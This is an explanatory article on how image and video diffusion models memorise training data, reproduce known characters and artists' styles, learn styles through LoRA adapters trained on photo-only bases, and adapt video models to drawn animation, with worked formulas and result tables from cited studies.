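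Their simplified mathematical model also predicts a larger gap for narrower conditions, because fewer training images fit them. That may help explain why some prompts trigger copying. If a name appears with essentially one training image, the model has little else to draw on. For example, when Nasr and colleagues entered only the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion returned a nearly exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

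### An experiment with 20,000 unique examples

Repeated items in the training data explain many copies, but they can't explain which items a model copies first when every item is different. The model might copy unusual items first, because they cause most of the error that remains late in training. It might instead start with items made of common parts, because those parts recur in training even though each item is unique. Or it might start copying everything at about the same time.

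*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on artificial data, because nobody can list and count all the parts of a real picture. The data were strings of symbols generated from a set of rules called the Random Hierarchy Model, which imitates the way a scene consists of objects and objects consist of parts. Starting from one symbol, the rules replace every symbol with a pair, so four rounds produce a string of 16. Each level has six possible symbols, and each symbol has four permitted pairs.

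The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set contained 20,000 different ones. A model that learned the rules without copying would therefore almost never produce a training string by chance.

The researchers gave the four pairs unequal probabilities at one level to make some parts more common than others. In one version, the probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. A string made mostly from the 48% pairs is typical of the data and a string made from the 12% pairs is rare, although each appears only once in the training set.

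The diffusion models in this experiment worked on symbols, so the noising process replaced symbols with random ones. The models first learned the rules and produced valid new strings. With further training they began to reproduce training strings, and on average those made from common parts appeared first. The training set had no duplicates, so deduplication could not have prevented the copying. The pattern held when the researchers applied the unequal probabilities at any of the three lower levels, but not at the top one.

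Models also copied parts before they copied whole strings. To measure this, the researchers had to allow for coincidence, since a model that follows the rules fairly will sometimes produce a half-string that is also in the training set. Their estimate of partial memorisation is

$$\lambda=\frac{N_c-N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of valid parts the model generated, $N_c$ is how many of them occur in the training set, and $f$ is the fraction of all valid parts of that kind that occur there. Suppose a model generates 1,000 valid half-strings, the training set contains 20% of the possible ones, and 360 of the model's half-strings are among them. Coincidence would account for about 200, so

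$$\lambda=\frac{360-200}{1000\times0.8}=0.2$$

The model behaves as if it copied one in five half-strings and composed the rest without bias. The estimate counts any surplus as copying, even if something else caused it.

In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose before the models produced any detectable number of complete copies, so a developer who checked only for complete copies at that point would have found nothing wrong.

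Models took longer to memorise more varied training sets, meaning those with more rare strings, and the delay was greater when the variety came from high-level rules than from low-level ones. If pictures behave the same way, varied subjects and compositions should delay memorisation more than varied textures. But variety only delayed memorisation, and it had less effect in larger networks. In one set of runs, more than 95% of the largest network's outputs were copies within 4,000 passes over the data, while the smallest network barely reached 10% after 100,000.

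### Typical faces and bland output

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each portrait has labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and the researchers used 38 of these labels to estimate how common each combination of features was. They trained a model on 10,000 portraits until about 29% of its outputs were copies. Portraits with common features again tended to be copied earlier.

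The study also tries to explain "slop", a popular word for bland machine-made material, which the researchers define as a shift towards common features. When the string models began to memorise, they produced the most common pairs more often than the training data justified and the rare ones less often, and the share of valid strings temporarily fell. The researchers suspect that the networks were reusing capacity that had supported rare patterns to store training examples. The portrait models similarly shifted towards common facial features before copying took over, and this phase lasted longer in the smaller of two networks. FID, the usual quality score, worsened during the phase in the smaller network but not in the larger one, so developers who rely on it might not notice the shift.

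This is good evidence about small datasets and long training, but it is less clear whether it explains bland pictures from commercial models. The portrait model was in this phase after about 10,000 passes over its data, and a base model trained on a billion images probably makes far fewer. Strengthening the caption's effect also makes outputs less varied, without memorisation. The finding is more likely to apply to a studio that trains a model for a long time on a few thousand of its own frames. If drawings behave like portraits, such a model would begin by overusing the standard smile and the three-quarter view, and would lose the odd poses an animator drew once.

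The finding must also be reconciled with Imagen's three copies of highly unusual images. Both results can hold if models copy typical items earlier on average but can still copy unusual ones. Captions may also matter, because an unusual caption can single out one image, and neither the string models nor the portrait models used text prompts.

### Known characters

A famous character may appear in thousands of training pictures, no two the same, including film frames, fan drawings, and pictures of toys and costumes, in different poses and styles. But a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls keep appearing with the name Mario, so a model learns the combination much as it learns what a dog looks like. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison with general concepts, and points out that methods designed for nearly exact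 copies are hard to apply to characters.

The researchers tested 50 characters from films, cartoons and games, mainly on an open image model called Playground v2.5. Another model, GPT-4V, judged whether each character was recognisable, with 82.5% accuracy. When the prompt was the character's name, the image model drew about 60% of the characters. When the prompt was a description of about 60 words that left out the name, it still drew about 48%.

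Prompts of five words that often accompany a character's name in LAION captions worked almost as well as the long descriptions, and prompts of 20 such words worked better. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

A 60-word description supplies much of the design, and a human illustrator who had never heard of Mario might draw something similar from it. The two-word prompt is stronger evidence because it does not mention a cap, a moustache or overalls, so the model must have got those details from its training. But the researchers selected prompts for their connection with each character, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users get a known character by accident.

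Companies mostly deal with this by filtering prompts. He and colleagues imitated one common method, in which a language model rewrites the prompt to avoid protected characters, and the number of characters drawn fell from about 30 to 14. It fell to about 4 when they also told the image model to avoid the character's name and associated keywords. Some newer services refuse the request. According to *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that named a protected character, logo or similar item, and most of the prompts they didn't refuse named commercial logos. Most of the models in the study refused less often when the prompt described the item without naming it. These refusals are weak evidence of what the underlying models have learned to draw.

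Finished animations are harder to interpret than controlled tests. In September 2026, a viral AI animation credited to the X account Antrofrog caused a dispute because its character design looked familiar. *Viral AI animation sparks controversy over familiar character design* (Fear, 2026) treated it as another case of AI struggling with originality. That may be right, but the finished clip alone cannot show where the resemblance came from. The model may have produced the design from a general prompt, or the user may have named the character, uploaded a picture of it or used an adapter trained on it. Telling these apart would require the prompt, any uploaded images and the model itself.

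Lang (2026), in *AI Account Rips Off Animated Short To Promote Filmmaking Classes*, reported a case from November 2026 in which a 30-second AI knock-off of *El empleo*, a hand-drawn short from 2008, had attracted millions of views. Someone remaking a film can give a model frames from it, so the knock-off is not evidence that the film was in the training data.

### What a larger or more varied corpus prevents

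A larger corpus usually lowers the risk that a model will copy any one picture, if the added pictures are different and the model does not train on each picture more often. A larger web crawl does not always meet these conditions. A popular poster that appears 100 times in one crawl may appear 1,000 times in a crawl ten times larger, so the model will train on it more often. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but they also have to look for repeated layouts and parts.

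More data has almost the opposite effect on characters. A model trained on one picture of Mario might copy it or learn nothing useful from it, but with thousands of varied pictures it can learn to draw Mario in new poses. This is the generalisation its developers intended, and it doesn't depend on any single picture. If half the pictures were deleted at random before training, the model's drawings of Mario would probably still be recognisable, just as two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces drew nearly the same new face.

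Training a model only on photographs does not reliably stop it from producing characters from comics and films. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas-XL-C, which was trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The prompts named the characters, and the examples are too few to show how often this happens. The paper also shows images from the dataset for some of the characters, which suggests that the photographs included likenesses, perhaps costumes or toys. To keep Spider-Man out of the training data, a developer would have to remove those photographs as well as comics and film frames.

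## Whether a model must see drawings in order to draw

A drawing style may be easier to keep out of a model than a famous character, because an ordinary street photograph contains no brushwork. For *Opt-In Art*, Ren and colleagues removed almost all art from a large set of photographs, trained a text-to-image model on the rest, and then gave it a few paintings by one artist at a time. They were testing whether it could learn the artist's style without the millions of artworks in an ordinary training set.

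### Building a model from photographs

The pictures came from SA-1B, a collection of photographs intended for research on separating objects from their backgrounds. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, wrote the captions. The researchers looked through 10,000 of the photographs and found incidental art in 315, mostly sculptures, stamps, logos and paintings.

The researchers filtered the set in two stages. The first deleted every image whose caption contained a word such as "painting" or "art", which removed 4.7% of the images. The second used CLIP to score how well each image matched a list of art terms. For each term, the researchers sorted a sample of images by score and looked for the point beyond which art stopped appearing. This stage removed another 16.7%. They kept images of buildings, however ornate. The final training set had 9.11 million pairs of images and captions.

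A second check of 10,000 images found art in about 70, or 0.7%, down from 3.15%. These included 38 sculptures, 12 logos, 12 art installations and 3 drawings, but no paintings.

The model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, has the same general design as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its autoencoder and denoising network learned only from the filtered photographs, and its text encoder was BERT, a language model. The researchers avoided CLIP because its code for "cubist" might carry information about how cubist paintings look. BERT may have learned from text that cubists broke objects into flat planes, but it has never processed an image of a cubist painting.

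Blank Canvas Diffusion was a weaker general model than Stable Diffusion. Its FID on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, was 23.60, compared with 12.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (lower is better). Ren and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their model's smaller scale and partly to differences between the datasets, such as the blurred faces in SA-1B. When they gave both models prompts that referred to famous paintings, Stable Diffusion reproduced them, while Blank Canvas Diffusion produced pictures with no recognisable artistic style.

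### How an adapter adds a style

The researchers then taught the model each artist's style with a LoRA adapter. A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it by a large matrix of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in that matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the matrix alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization*, write the layer's new output as

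$$h' = W_0h + b + \gamma BAh$$

$h$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, and $b$ is a fixed offset. $A$ has $r$ rows and $q$ columns, and $B$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than both $p$ and $q$. $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adapter.

Each row of $A$ measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input. The matching column of $B$ is a pattern to add to the output in proportion to that strength. An adapter of rank 4 can therefore make only four such adjustments at that layer, however many pictures it is trained on.

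This saves many parameters. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes a denoising network whose widest layers handle lists of 1,280 numbers. A square matrix of that width has 1,280 × 1,280, or 1,638,400, weights. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ have 5,120 weights each, or 10,240 together, about 0.6% of the full matrix.

A rank-1 adapter that changes selected matrices in 16 attention blocks has 99,648 parameters. A single colour picture 512 pixels square has 786,432 values. An adapter that small has little room to store paintings outright, although people often use higher ranks.

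Training starts from the unchanged base model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) explain in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that developers set one of the two thin matrices to zero and fill the other with random numbers, so the product $BA$ is zero at first.

Ren and colleagues gave each painting a caption $C$ describing its content, such as "people walking along a riverside path". They made a second caption, $C^*$, by adding "in the style of V* art", where V* is a placeholder for the artist. The training objective has two parts. The first, the style loss, is the usual noise-prediction error for the painting with its longer caption:

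$$L_S = \left\|\epsilon_{\text{adapted}}(x_t, C^*, t)-\epsilon\right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{adapted}}$ is the noise the model predicts with the adapter attached. This loss falls as the adapted model gets better at removing noise from the artist's paintings.

The second part, the content loss, uses the same noisy painting with the plain caption. It compares the adapted model's guess with the guess the base model would have made:

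$$L_C = \left\|\epsilon_{\text{adapted}}(x_t, C, t)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, C, t)\right\|^2$$

The total loss is $L_S + wL_C$, and the researchers set $w$ to 50. The content loss is zero at the start, because the adapter does nothing yet, and it rises if the adapter changes how the model responds to plain captions. The adapter therefore learns to apply the style only when the prompt includes the added phrase.

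The phrase matters in this arrangement. *AI-Experiment* (2026), an augmented-reality art project, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an artist's pictures without captions. Its developers dropped a training loss with a similar purpose because it kept pulling the results back to the original model's style. Without that loss, the model took on the artist's style but could no longer follow prompts reliably.

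### What the tests found

The researchers chose 17 artists from the WikiArt website, including Monet, Hokusai, Picasso and Lichtenstein. They picked 9 to 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average, with similar colours, brushwork and subjects. They generated pictures from 500 prompts and scored them with the Contrastive Style Descriptor, a network that measures how similar two pictures are in style. Each generated picture's score was its average similarity to the artist's chosen paintings.

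The researchers also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw three reference pictures by an artist and chose which of two other pictures was closer in style. After removing unreliable participants, such as those who simply preferred photographs, the researchers had 2,242 judgements from 42 people.

The main comparison was with Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The adapter on the photo-only model scored 0.34 for style, and Stable Diffusion scored 0.22. Participants preferred the adapter's pictures for style 76.2% of the time. Its pictures matched the content of the prompts less well, scoring 0.21 against 0.26.

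StyleAligned, a method that needs no extra training, did better. It lets the network's attention layers use one reference picture while generating a new one. With Stable Diffusion as its base, it had a style score of 0.47, and participants chose the photo-only model's pictures over its results only 31.5% of the time. With the photo-only base, its score fell to 0.22.

In a smaller comparison on five of the painters, style scores depend on the base model in the same way. The comparison includes StyleID, another method that needs no extra training.

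| Method | Photo-only base | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on several paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The two training-free methods depend on features that the base model has already learned, and a model trained on photographs seems to have few that suit paintings. An adapter can add the missing features because it changes how the network responds to its input. A model trained on art could therefore pick up a style from one picture without further training, while the photo-only model needed several pictures and a training run.

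People saw almost no difference between the adapters on the two bases, although the adapter row appears to show that prior training on art made the adapter worse. For restyling existing pictures, they preferred the adapter on the photo-only base to the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 52.6% of the time. The study's judgements were spread over at least nine comparisons, an average of at most about 250 each, so that result is indistinguishable from a tie. The settings may also have suited one base better than the other. For example, Ren and colleagues had to put adapter weights throughout Stable Diffusion because restricting them to the later part of the network gave worse results.

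### How fair the comparisons were

The 0.34 and 0.22 scores overstate the adapter's advantage. The researchers compared both sets of pictures with the paintings used to train the adapter, which they had chosen for their consistency. Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, so it would lose points for a good imitation of Picasso from a different period than those paintings.

The name may also have had less effect in longer prompts. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) compared generated pictures with the average of the named artist's real work. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity was 0.59 with simple prompts and 0.53 with complex ones.

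Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and prompting with an artist's name has since become a poor test of what a model has learned about art. Su and colleagues found that artist names often had little or no effect in two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that the models may still imitate a style if the prompt describes it. A stronger test would put the same adapter on a recent art-trained model, since *Opt-In Art* made that comparison only with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

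The style score is also a limited measure, because it hardly changes when the base model is trained on far fewer images. In a controlled experiment, Ren and colleagues trained two small models on 100,000 images each, almost 99% fewer than the full model, using filtered photographs for one and the unfiltered set for the other. With the same 17 adapters, they had style scores of 0.35 and 0.32, compared with 0.34 for the full model. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell to between 0.17 and 0.18. An adapter can apparently add an artist's colours and textures to a poor base model's pictures, but it relies on the base model for the people, boats and trees.

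Ren and colleagues take the similar scores of the two small models as evidence that art in the base training data does little to help adaptation. However, they compared a model trained on roughly 3% art with one trained on less than 1%. They estimate that about a third of the images used in Stable Diffusion's final training stage contained art, and the experiment included no model trained on a share close to that.

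### Leftover art and the art in photographs

A small percentage of the filtered set can still be thousands of images. If 0.7% of the images contained art, that would be about 65,000. Three drawings turned up in a sample of 10,000, which suggests roughly 2,700 in the whole set, although an estimate based on three examples is very uncertain. The sample contained no paintings, but the whole set could still plausibly contain up to about 2,700.

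The remaining drawings probably taught the model little that a user could prompt it to use. The first filter had removed images whose captions contained obvious art words, so the captions of any drawings left did not identify them as drawings. A drawing on a café wall, for instance, might have had a caption about a café. These drawings were also too varied to explain how one adapter produced recognisable Matisse and another recognisable Hokusai. The experiment cannot rule out that the drawings taught the network something general about flat colour or outlines.

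Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographs also reflect artistic choices, such as framing, lighting and composition, which the filter could not remove. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can learn to imitate a painter without much exposure to paintings, but not that it can do so without human-made pictures, since people took the photographs and painted the examples for the adapters.

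The choice of artists also limits the result, though several used strong outlines, so the method is not restricted to soft brushwork. None of the tests measured whether the model could keep a character's design the same from one picture to the next, as an illustrator or animator must. The full-scale result also comes from one research group and one base model trained only on photos.

### Imitating a style and arriving at one

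An adapter that produces a Hokusai-like wave has learned from Hokusai's prints, so it is imitating them even if no print shows that particular wave. To originate a style, a model would have to produce a drawn look that none of its training pictures had. A model could imitate well and still be unable to do this, so the adapter tests cannot settle whether a model can originate a style.

The prompts about famous paintings come closer, but the results are hard to interpret. Before adaptation, the photo-only model did not draw or paint when prompted to. This may mean that it couldn't, or only that it had never learned the words for drawing and painting, because the filter had removed captions containing them.

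The training objective of a photo-only diffusion model does not encourage drawing. It rewards removing noise from photographs, and the network can give every pixel any colour, so simplifying a face to a few lines would only increase the error. A human artist with a pen has far fewer options and must leave most things out.

An earlier experiment tested what happens when a program has similar limits. Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, trained programs called agents to control a simulated brush. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the agents' finished pictures from photographs of celebrities. After each stroke, an agent received a reward equal to the improvement in the discriminator's score:

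$$r_t = D(\text{canvas after stroke }t)-D(\text{canvas after stroke }t-1)$$

The agents never saw a human drawing. With 17 strokes per picture, some drew a circle for the outline of a face, dots for the eyes, and single lines for the nose and mouth. They often used bright colours and thin strokes, although the reward did not specify either. With 1,000 strokes, the pictures were much more realistic. Agents that had the same tools and trained alongside one another also developed different styles, one closer to line drawing and another with more realistic shading.

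Mellor and colleagues' agents learned to make simple drawings from photographs of faces and a limit on the number of strokes, which is a direct counterexample to the claim that a program must see drawings in order to draw. The evidence is mostly visual, though, and the researchers selected agents to show what was possible. Some agents with a black pen produced only slight variations on one picture. People also designed the brushes and set the stroke limit, and those decisions account for much of the drawn look.

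The results also do not show that a program could arrive at something like cubism, which changed what a picture was supposed to do. The agents' goal was always to produce pictures that resembled photographs, and the pictures were abstract because the agents had only a few strokes to work with. *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium* (2026) concerns a more extreme case, in which generative networks train without any data. Such a network cannot imitate training images, but it also has no examples from which to learn what a face or a tree looks like.

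This kind of originality is therefore possible in principle, but it has little to do with how commercial image models normally work. They learn to match a large body of existing pictures, and users usually ask for styles that already exist.

### Consent and protection

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that developers could build a model on photographs and add only the styles of artists who agree to take part. A well-funded group could afford the training, which took 11,432 hours of processor time on A100 chips, compared with about 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But developers would have to accept a weaker base model or spend more on training.

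The experiment tested the technical side of this idea more than it tested consent, since nearly all of the 17 artists were dead and the paintings came from a website. The researchers also worked with a living artist, Alan Kenny, who gave permission to use his work and told them that he recognised his style in the results. The photographs used to train the base model also raise questions of permission.

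Leaving an artist's work out of the base training data does not protect the artist's style for long if users can add it later with an adapter trained on a few dozen paintings. Yeh and colleagues also note that users can attach an adapter to a different base model from the one it was trained on, adjust its strength, or combine it with other adapters. By 2024, users were sometimes uploading thousands of customised models to a single website in a week.

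Leaving works out of the training data can still stop users from getting a style by naming it. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images of a style a base model needs before it can imitate that style. They took two sets of 400 art styles, counted how often each style appeared in the training data of several Stable Diffusion models, and looked for the point at which the models' imitations suddenly improved. That point fell between 112 and 241 images, depending on the model and the set of styles.

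Verma and colleagues estimated these figures from existing models by comparing artists who appeared often in the training data with artists who appeared rarely. They assumed that every image of a style was equally useful. Adding or removing an artist's works and retraining would have been a more direct test, but far too expensive. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles agreed closely with the study's scores.

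An adapter can learn a style from far fewer pictures than a base model needs, partly because all of its training concentrates on that style. An artist with 60 pictures online might be safe from being copied by a user who types the artist's name into an older base model, but not by one who downloads the pictures and trains an adapter on them.

Removing an artist's work from the training data can also be harder than it seems. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have only 19 images there, yet the models imitated him well. Verma and colleagues found another 15,850 images under the name "Mossa". A developer who honoured an opt-out by searching captions for the full name would have missed almost all of them.

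Removing nearly all art has a stronger effect than removing one artist, as StyleAligned's poor results on the photo-only base show. Someone copying a style with that base would have to collect several pictures and train an adapter, while one picture may be enough with an art-trained base. The test cannot show whether one picture is enough for an artist whose own work was left out of training, because Stable Diffusion's training data already included work by many of the painters tested. Van Gogh alone had about 213,000 images in the training data that Verma and colleagues examined.

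## What drawn animation teaches a video model

An adapter trained on a few dozen paintings can give a still picture a drawn look, but a cartoon also has to move, and animated motion differs from what a camera records. Video models learn motion mostly from live-action footage, so researchers have tried training them further on cartoons. This has clearly improved how the frames look, but it is less clear how much the models have learned about drawn timing and exaggeration.

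### How drawn motion differs from filmed motion

Animation usually runs at 24 frames a second, but animators rarely make 24 drawings for each second. *Sakuga-42M Dataset* (Pan, Zhu and Mu, 2024) explains that animators working "on twos" show each drawing for two frames, which takes 12 drawings a second. Those working "on threes" need only 8.

Some shots need fewer still. Suppose a character who is looking left hears a noise and whips round to the right, all in one second:

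| Drawing | Frames | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1–10 | 10 frames |
| Head pulled back slightly before the turn | 11–12 | 2 frames |
| Smear | 13 | 1 frame |
| Head turned too far to the right | 14–15 | 2 frames |
| Head settled, facing right | 16–24 | 9 frames |

When a second of animation has 24 frames but only five drawings, only four of the 23 steps from one frame to the next contain any change. In live-action footage, nearly every step does. Some drawings are smears, which are deliberately distorted so that viewers see speed. In a head turn, for example, the face may be stretched along the path of the turn into a shape that can't be filmed because no real head has it.

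*AniMatrix* (2026), a paper from a Tencent team that built a video model for anime, gives other examples. A character may hang in the air mid-leap for emphasis, or shrink to a big-headed "chibi" figure for a joke. The team argues that live-action clips all follow the same physical laws, so almost any large sample teaches a model similar motion. Anime conventions vary between studios and directors and sometimes contradict one another.

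Drawn frames also have flat areas of colour, thin outlines and no motion blur, which cause trouble for models that work on compressed images. In *ToonCrafter*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that blur in live-action video hides the loss of detail from compression, while sharp outlines make it visible. They built a decoder that takes detail from two finished frames. It rebuilt cartoon clips with an average signal-to-noise score of 33.83 decibels, against 29.49 for the ordinary decoder, which corresponds to roughly 60% less squared error.

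### Why interpolation goes wrong

Interpolation means making the frames between two given ones. Many programs do this by estimating optical flow, a map of where each point in one frame goes in the next, and then sliding each point along a straight line. If a point starts at $p_0$ and ends at $p_1$, its position after a fraction $\tau$ of the time is

$$p(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,p_0+\tau\,p_1$$

This works when the frames are close together, as they are in filmed video, but key drawings can be far apart. For example, an arm one unit long, with the shoulder at (0, 0), might swing down from pointing left to pointing right, moving the hand from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Halfway through, the formula puts the hand at (0, 0), on top of the shoulder, so the arm has zero length. The hand should be at (0, −1), with the arm hanging straight down.

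Flat colour also makes the matching harder, because all the points inside a red coat look alike. A hand that was behind the character's back has no matching point at all. In tests by Xing and colleagues, programs of this kind made a walking figure drift without stepping, and hands and arms dissolved.

Diffusion models generate the missing frames from what they have learned about motion, so they can swing the arm properly. But when Xing and colleagues gave two cartoon frames to a model trained mainly on live action, it sometimes put photographic-looking content between them. The timing can also be wrong even when every frame looks good. If a model spreads the head turn evenly over 24 frames, the character turns slowly, without the pause or the snap.

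### Collections of drawings and cartoons

Danbooru is a website where users post anime-style illustrations, including a great deal of fan art, and tag each one with details such as the character, artist, pose, hair colour and clothing. Danbooru2021, a copy made for researchers, has about 4.9 million images and 162 million tags, or around 33 per image. The people who post the images are often not the artists, so they cannot license them for training. Fan art of a studio's character may also involve the studio's rights. Nearly all the images are stills, so they can teach a model what characters look like but not how they move.

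Sakuga-42M was the first large public collection of cartoon clips. Pan and colleagues gathered more than 150,000 videos from YouTube, Twitter and animation communities, and software cut them into about 1.2 million clips. The cartoons date from the 1950s to the 2020s and come mainly from Japan, the United States, China and Europe. Some clips show rough drawings or uncoloured line art.

The researchers deleted repeated neighbouring frames, which removed 45% of the total and left 42 million. At 24 frames a second, that is an average of about 13 different frames per second of video. The number of drawings per second is probably lower, because every frame differs when the camera pans across a single drawing.

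Each clip has tags, a written description, scores for attractiveness and movement, and a content rating. Software made nearly all of these. One model tagged sampled frames, another described them, and ChatGPT combined the results into a caption. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that captions of complicated scenes can get the relations between characters wrong. More than 80% of the videos are only 480 pixels high. *MagicAnime* (2025), which introduces another cartoon dataset, reports that most of Pan and colleagues' clips last less than two seconds.

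The rights to the videos are unclear. Pan and colleagues describe them as available under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, but also state that all rights belong to the original creators. The licence is unlikely to cover every video, because a user who uploads a television episode cannot license it on the owner's behalf, and one sample clip has a Pokémon tag. The researchers distribute links instead of videos and ask people to use the collection only for academic work. In a matter separate from the cartoon rights, a preprint server later removed their paper because Pan, who submitted it, did not have the right to agree to the server's licence.

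Companies have since built larger private collections. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Frontiers of Animation Video Generation in the Sora Era*, kept more than 10 million clips from a million animation videos to train AniSora. The Tencent team behind *AniMatrix* cut about 150 million clips down to 6 million, then had professional reviewers pick the best million and, from those, about 500,000. The team describes its sources as "publicly available anime media" processed only for research, but the model runs on Tencent Video's commercial production platform and serves more than 60 studios.

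Even a huge anime collection contains little of the motion that makes anime distinctive. In the Tencent collection, conversation and everyday acting made up about 45% of the clips, while showpiece action and extreme distortion together made up less than 5%. The team therefore gave each clip a sampling weight of

$$w=\left(\frac{1}{n_s\,n_m\,n_c\,n_v}\right)^{0.7}$$

where the four counts are the numbers of clips that share its style, motion, camera work and visual effects. If one clip's type of motion is ten times rarer than another's and the clips are otherwise alike, the software picks the rarer one about five times as often.

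Filtering can also remove much of the timing that an animator would want a model to learn. Xing and colleagues discarded clips with little movement, and Jiang and colleagues filtered out still images and quick flashbacks. Pan and colleagues deleted repeated frames, which removes every hold. *AniMatrix* warns that quality filters designed for live action flag held drawings and smears as faults, and describes extra filters made for anime.

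### What training on cartoons improved

ToonCrafter, a model by Xing and colleagues, provides the clearest test of what drawn clips add. They started with DynamiCrafter, which had been trained on about 10 million live-action clips, and trained it further on 270,000 cartoon clips. DynamiCrafter has separate layers for appearance within a frame and motion between frames, so they could train one group while keeping the other fixed. They scored the results against real cartoon clips using FVD, a video counterpart of FID for which lower scores are better.

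| What the researchers trained on cartoons | FVD |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.62 |
| Only the part that interprets the input frames | 81.45 |
| That part, the appearance layers and the motion layers | 70.73 |
| That part and the appearance layers, with the motion layers fixed | 52.73 |

Training on cartoons cut the score by 39% in the best version, but also training the motion layers made the result worse. Xing and colleagues conclude that the model should learn its visual style from cartoons and keep what it learned about motion from live action. They argue that cartoon motion must resemble real motion at a high level, or viewers would not recognise it.

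The test does not include a model given the same amount of extra training on live-action clips, though that would probably not make the frames look more drawn. The motion layers may also have done poorly because of the small number of cartoons, and the researchers blame the imbalance between 270,000 new clips and 10 million old ones. They also split their clips at random, so the test clips may have come from the same cartoons as the training clips.

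The finished system, with the new decoder, scored 43.92. The best rival, which the researchers had also trained on their cartoons, scored 98.96. In a study with 24 participants, ToonCrafter received 69% of the votes for best motion.

Pan and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that animates still pictures, on their collection, and its FVD fell from 307.6 to 92.3. They did not train it on smaller samples, so we don't know how many clips it needed. They did vary the amount of training data for models that match clips with descriptions. One such model got most of its improvement from a tenth of the collection, or 120,000 clips. It picked the right clip out of 2,560 for 18.3% of descriptions before training on cartoons, 45.5% after training on that tenth, and 57.1% after training on the whole collection.

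Their video model learned only from sequences without repeated frames, so a separate program had to put the holds back. It classified each clip as on ones, twos or threes and repeated the drawings to match. This gives a clip a plausible overall rhythm but cannot reproduce the head turn above, where the five drawings last 10, 2, 1, 2 and 9 frames.

AniSora used far more drawn material. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of CogVideoX, a general model trained on 35 million clips, on their animation collection. In ratings by twenty expert volunteers, AniSora scored 70.13 overall, against 53.29 for CogVideoX. Automated measures also showed smoother video and more consistent characters. However, AniSora scored 48.45 for amount of motion, against 73.07 for CogVideoX. Jiang and colleagues say that clips with large movements often looked distorted, so they accepted less movement to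 get better quality. AniSora works better than CogVideoX for many shots, but these results are poor evidence that it learned exaggerated motion.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the drawn data either, because the researchers also changed other parts of the system. A smaller experiment came closer by keeping the video data the same and adding about 270 still illustrations from a manga with an unusual style. After 5,000 training steps, the videos in that style were more stable and looked better. A few hundred still drawings can apparently help a video model keep an unfamiliar style consistent from one frame to the next.

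### Whether a model must unlearn live action

The Tencent team takes almost the opposite view from Xing and colleagues. *AniMatrix* argues that knowledge of physical motion holds a model back because it smooths away the exaggeration. The team trained Wan 2.2, a general video model, on the 6 million clips, then on the smaller, better sets. Training collapsed when it started with extreme distortion, so in the second stage the team introduced it gradually, along with faster motion and more varied styles.

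They then trained a second model to score faces, limbs, lines and motion, using about 20,000 clips that people had rated. The video model generated several versions of each shot, and the team trained it to favour the higher-scoring ones. When the scores were close, professional animators chose between the versions. Both the drawings and people's judgement of animation therefore shaped the result.

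In the main test, 15 professionals with experience in animation or motion graphics rated clips from 1 to 5. Each model received the same first frames and equivalent prompts.

| Model | Following the prompt | Artistic motion | Freedom from unintended distortion | Overall look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 3.44 | 3.98 |
| Seedance-Pro 1.0 | 3.12 | 3.26 | 3.84 | 4.09 |
| AniMatrix | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.82 | 4.19 |

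AniMatrix scored 0.76 points higher than its base model for motion but only 0.21 higher for overall look. This is better evidence than AniSora's that a model can learn animators' conventions of movement. The team attributes the gains to the order of training and a new way of entering production tags, such as "smear" or "dolly zoom". The main results do not separate the effects of these two changes from those of the anime clips or the preference training, so they do not show how much the drawn data contributed.

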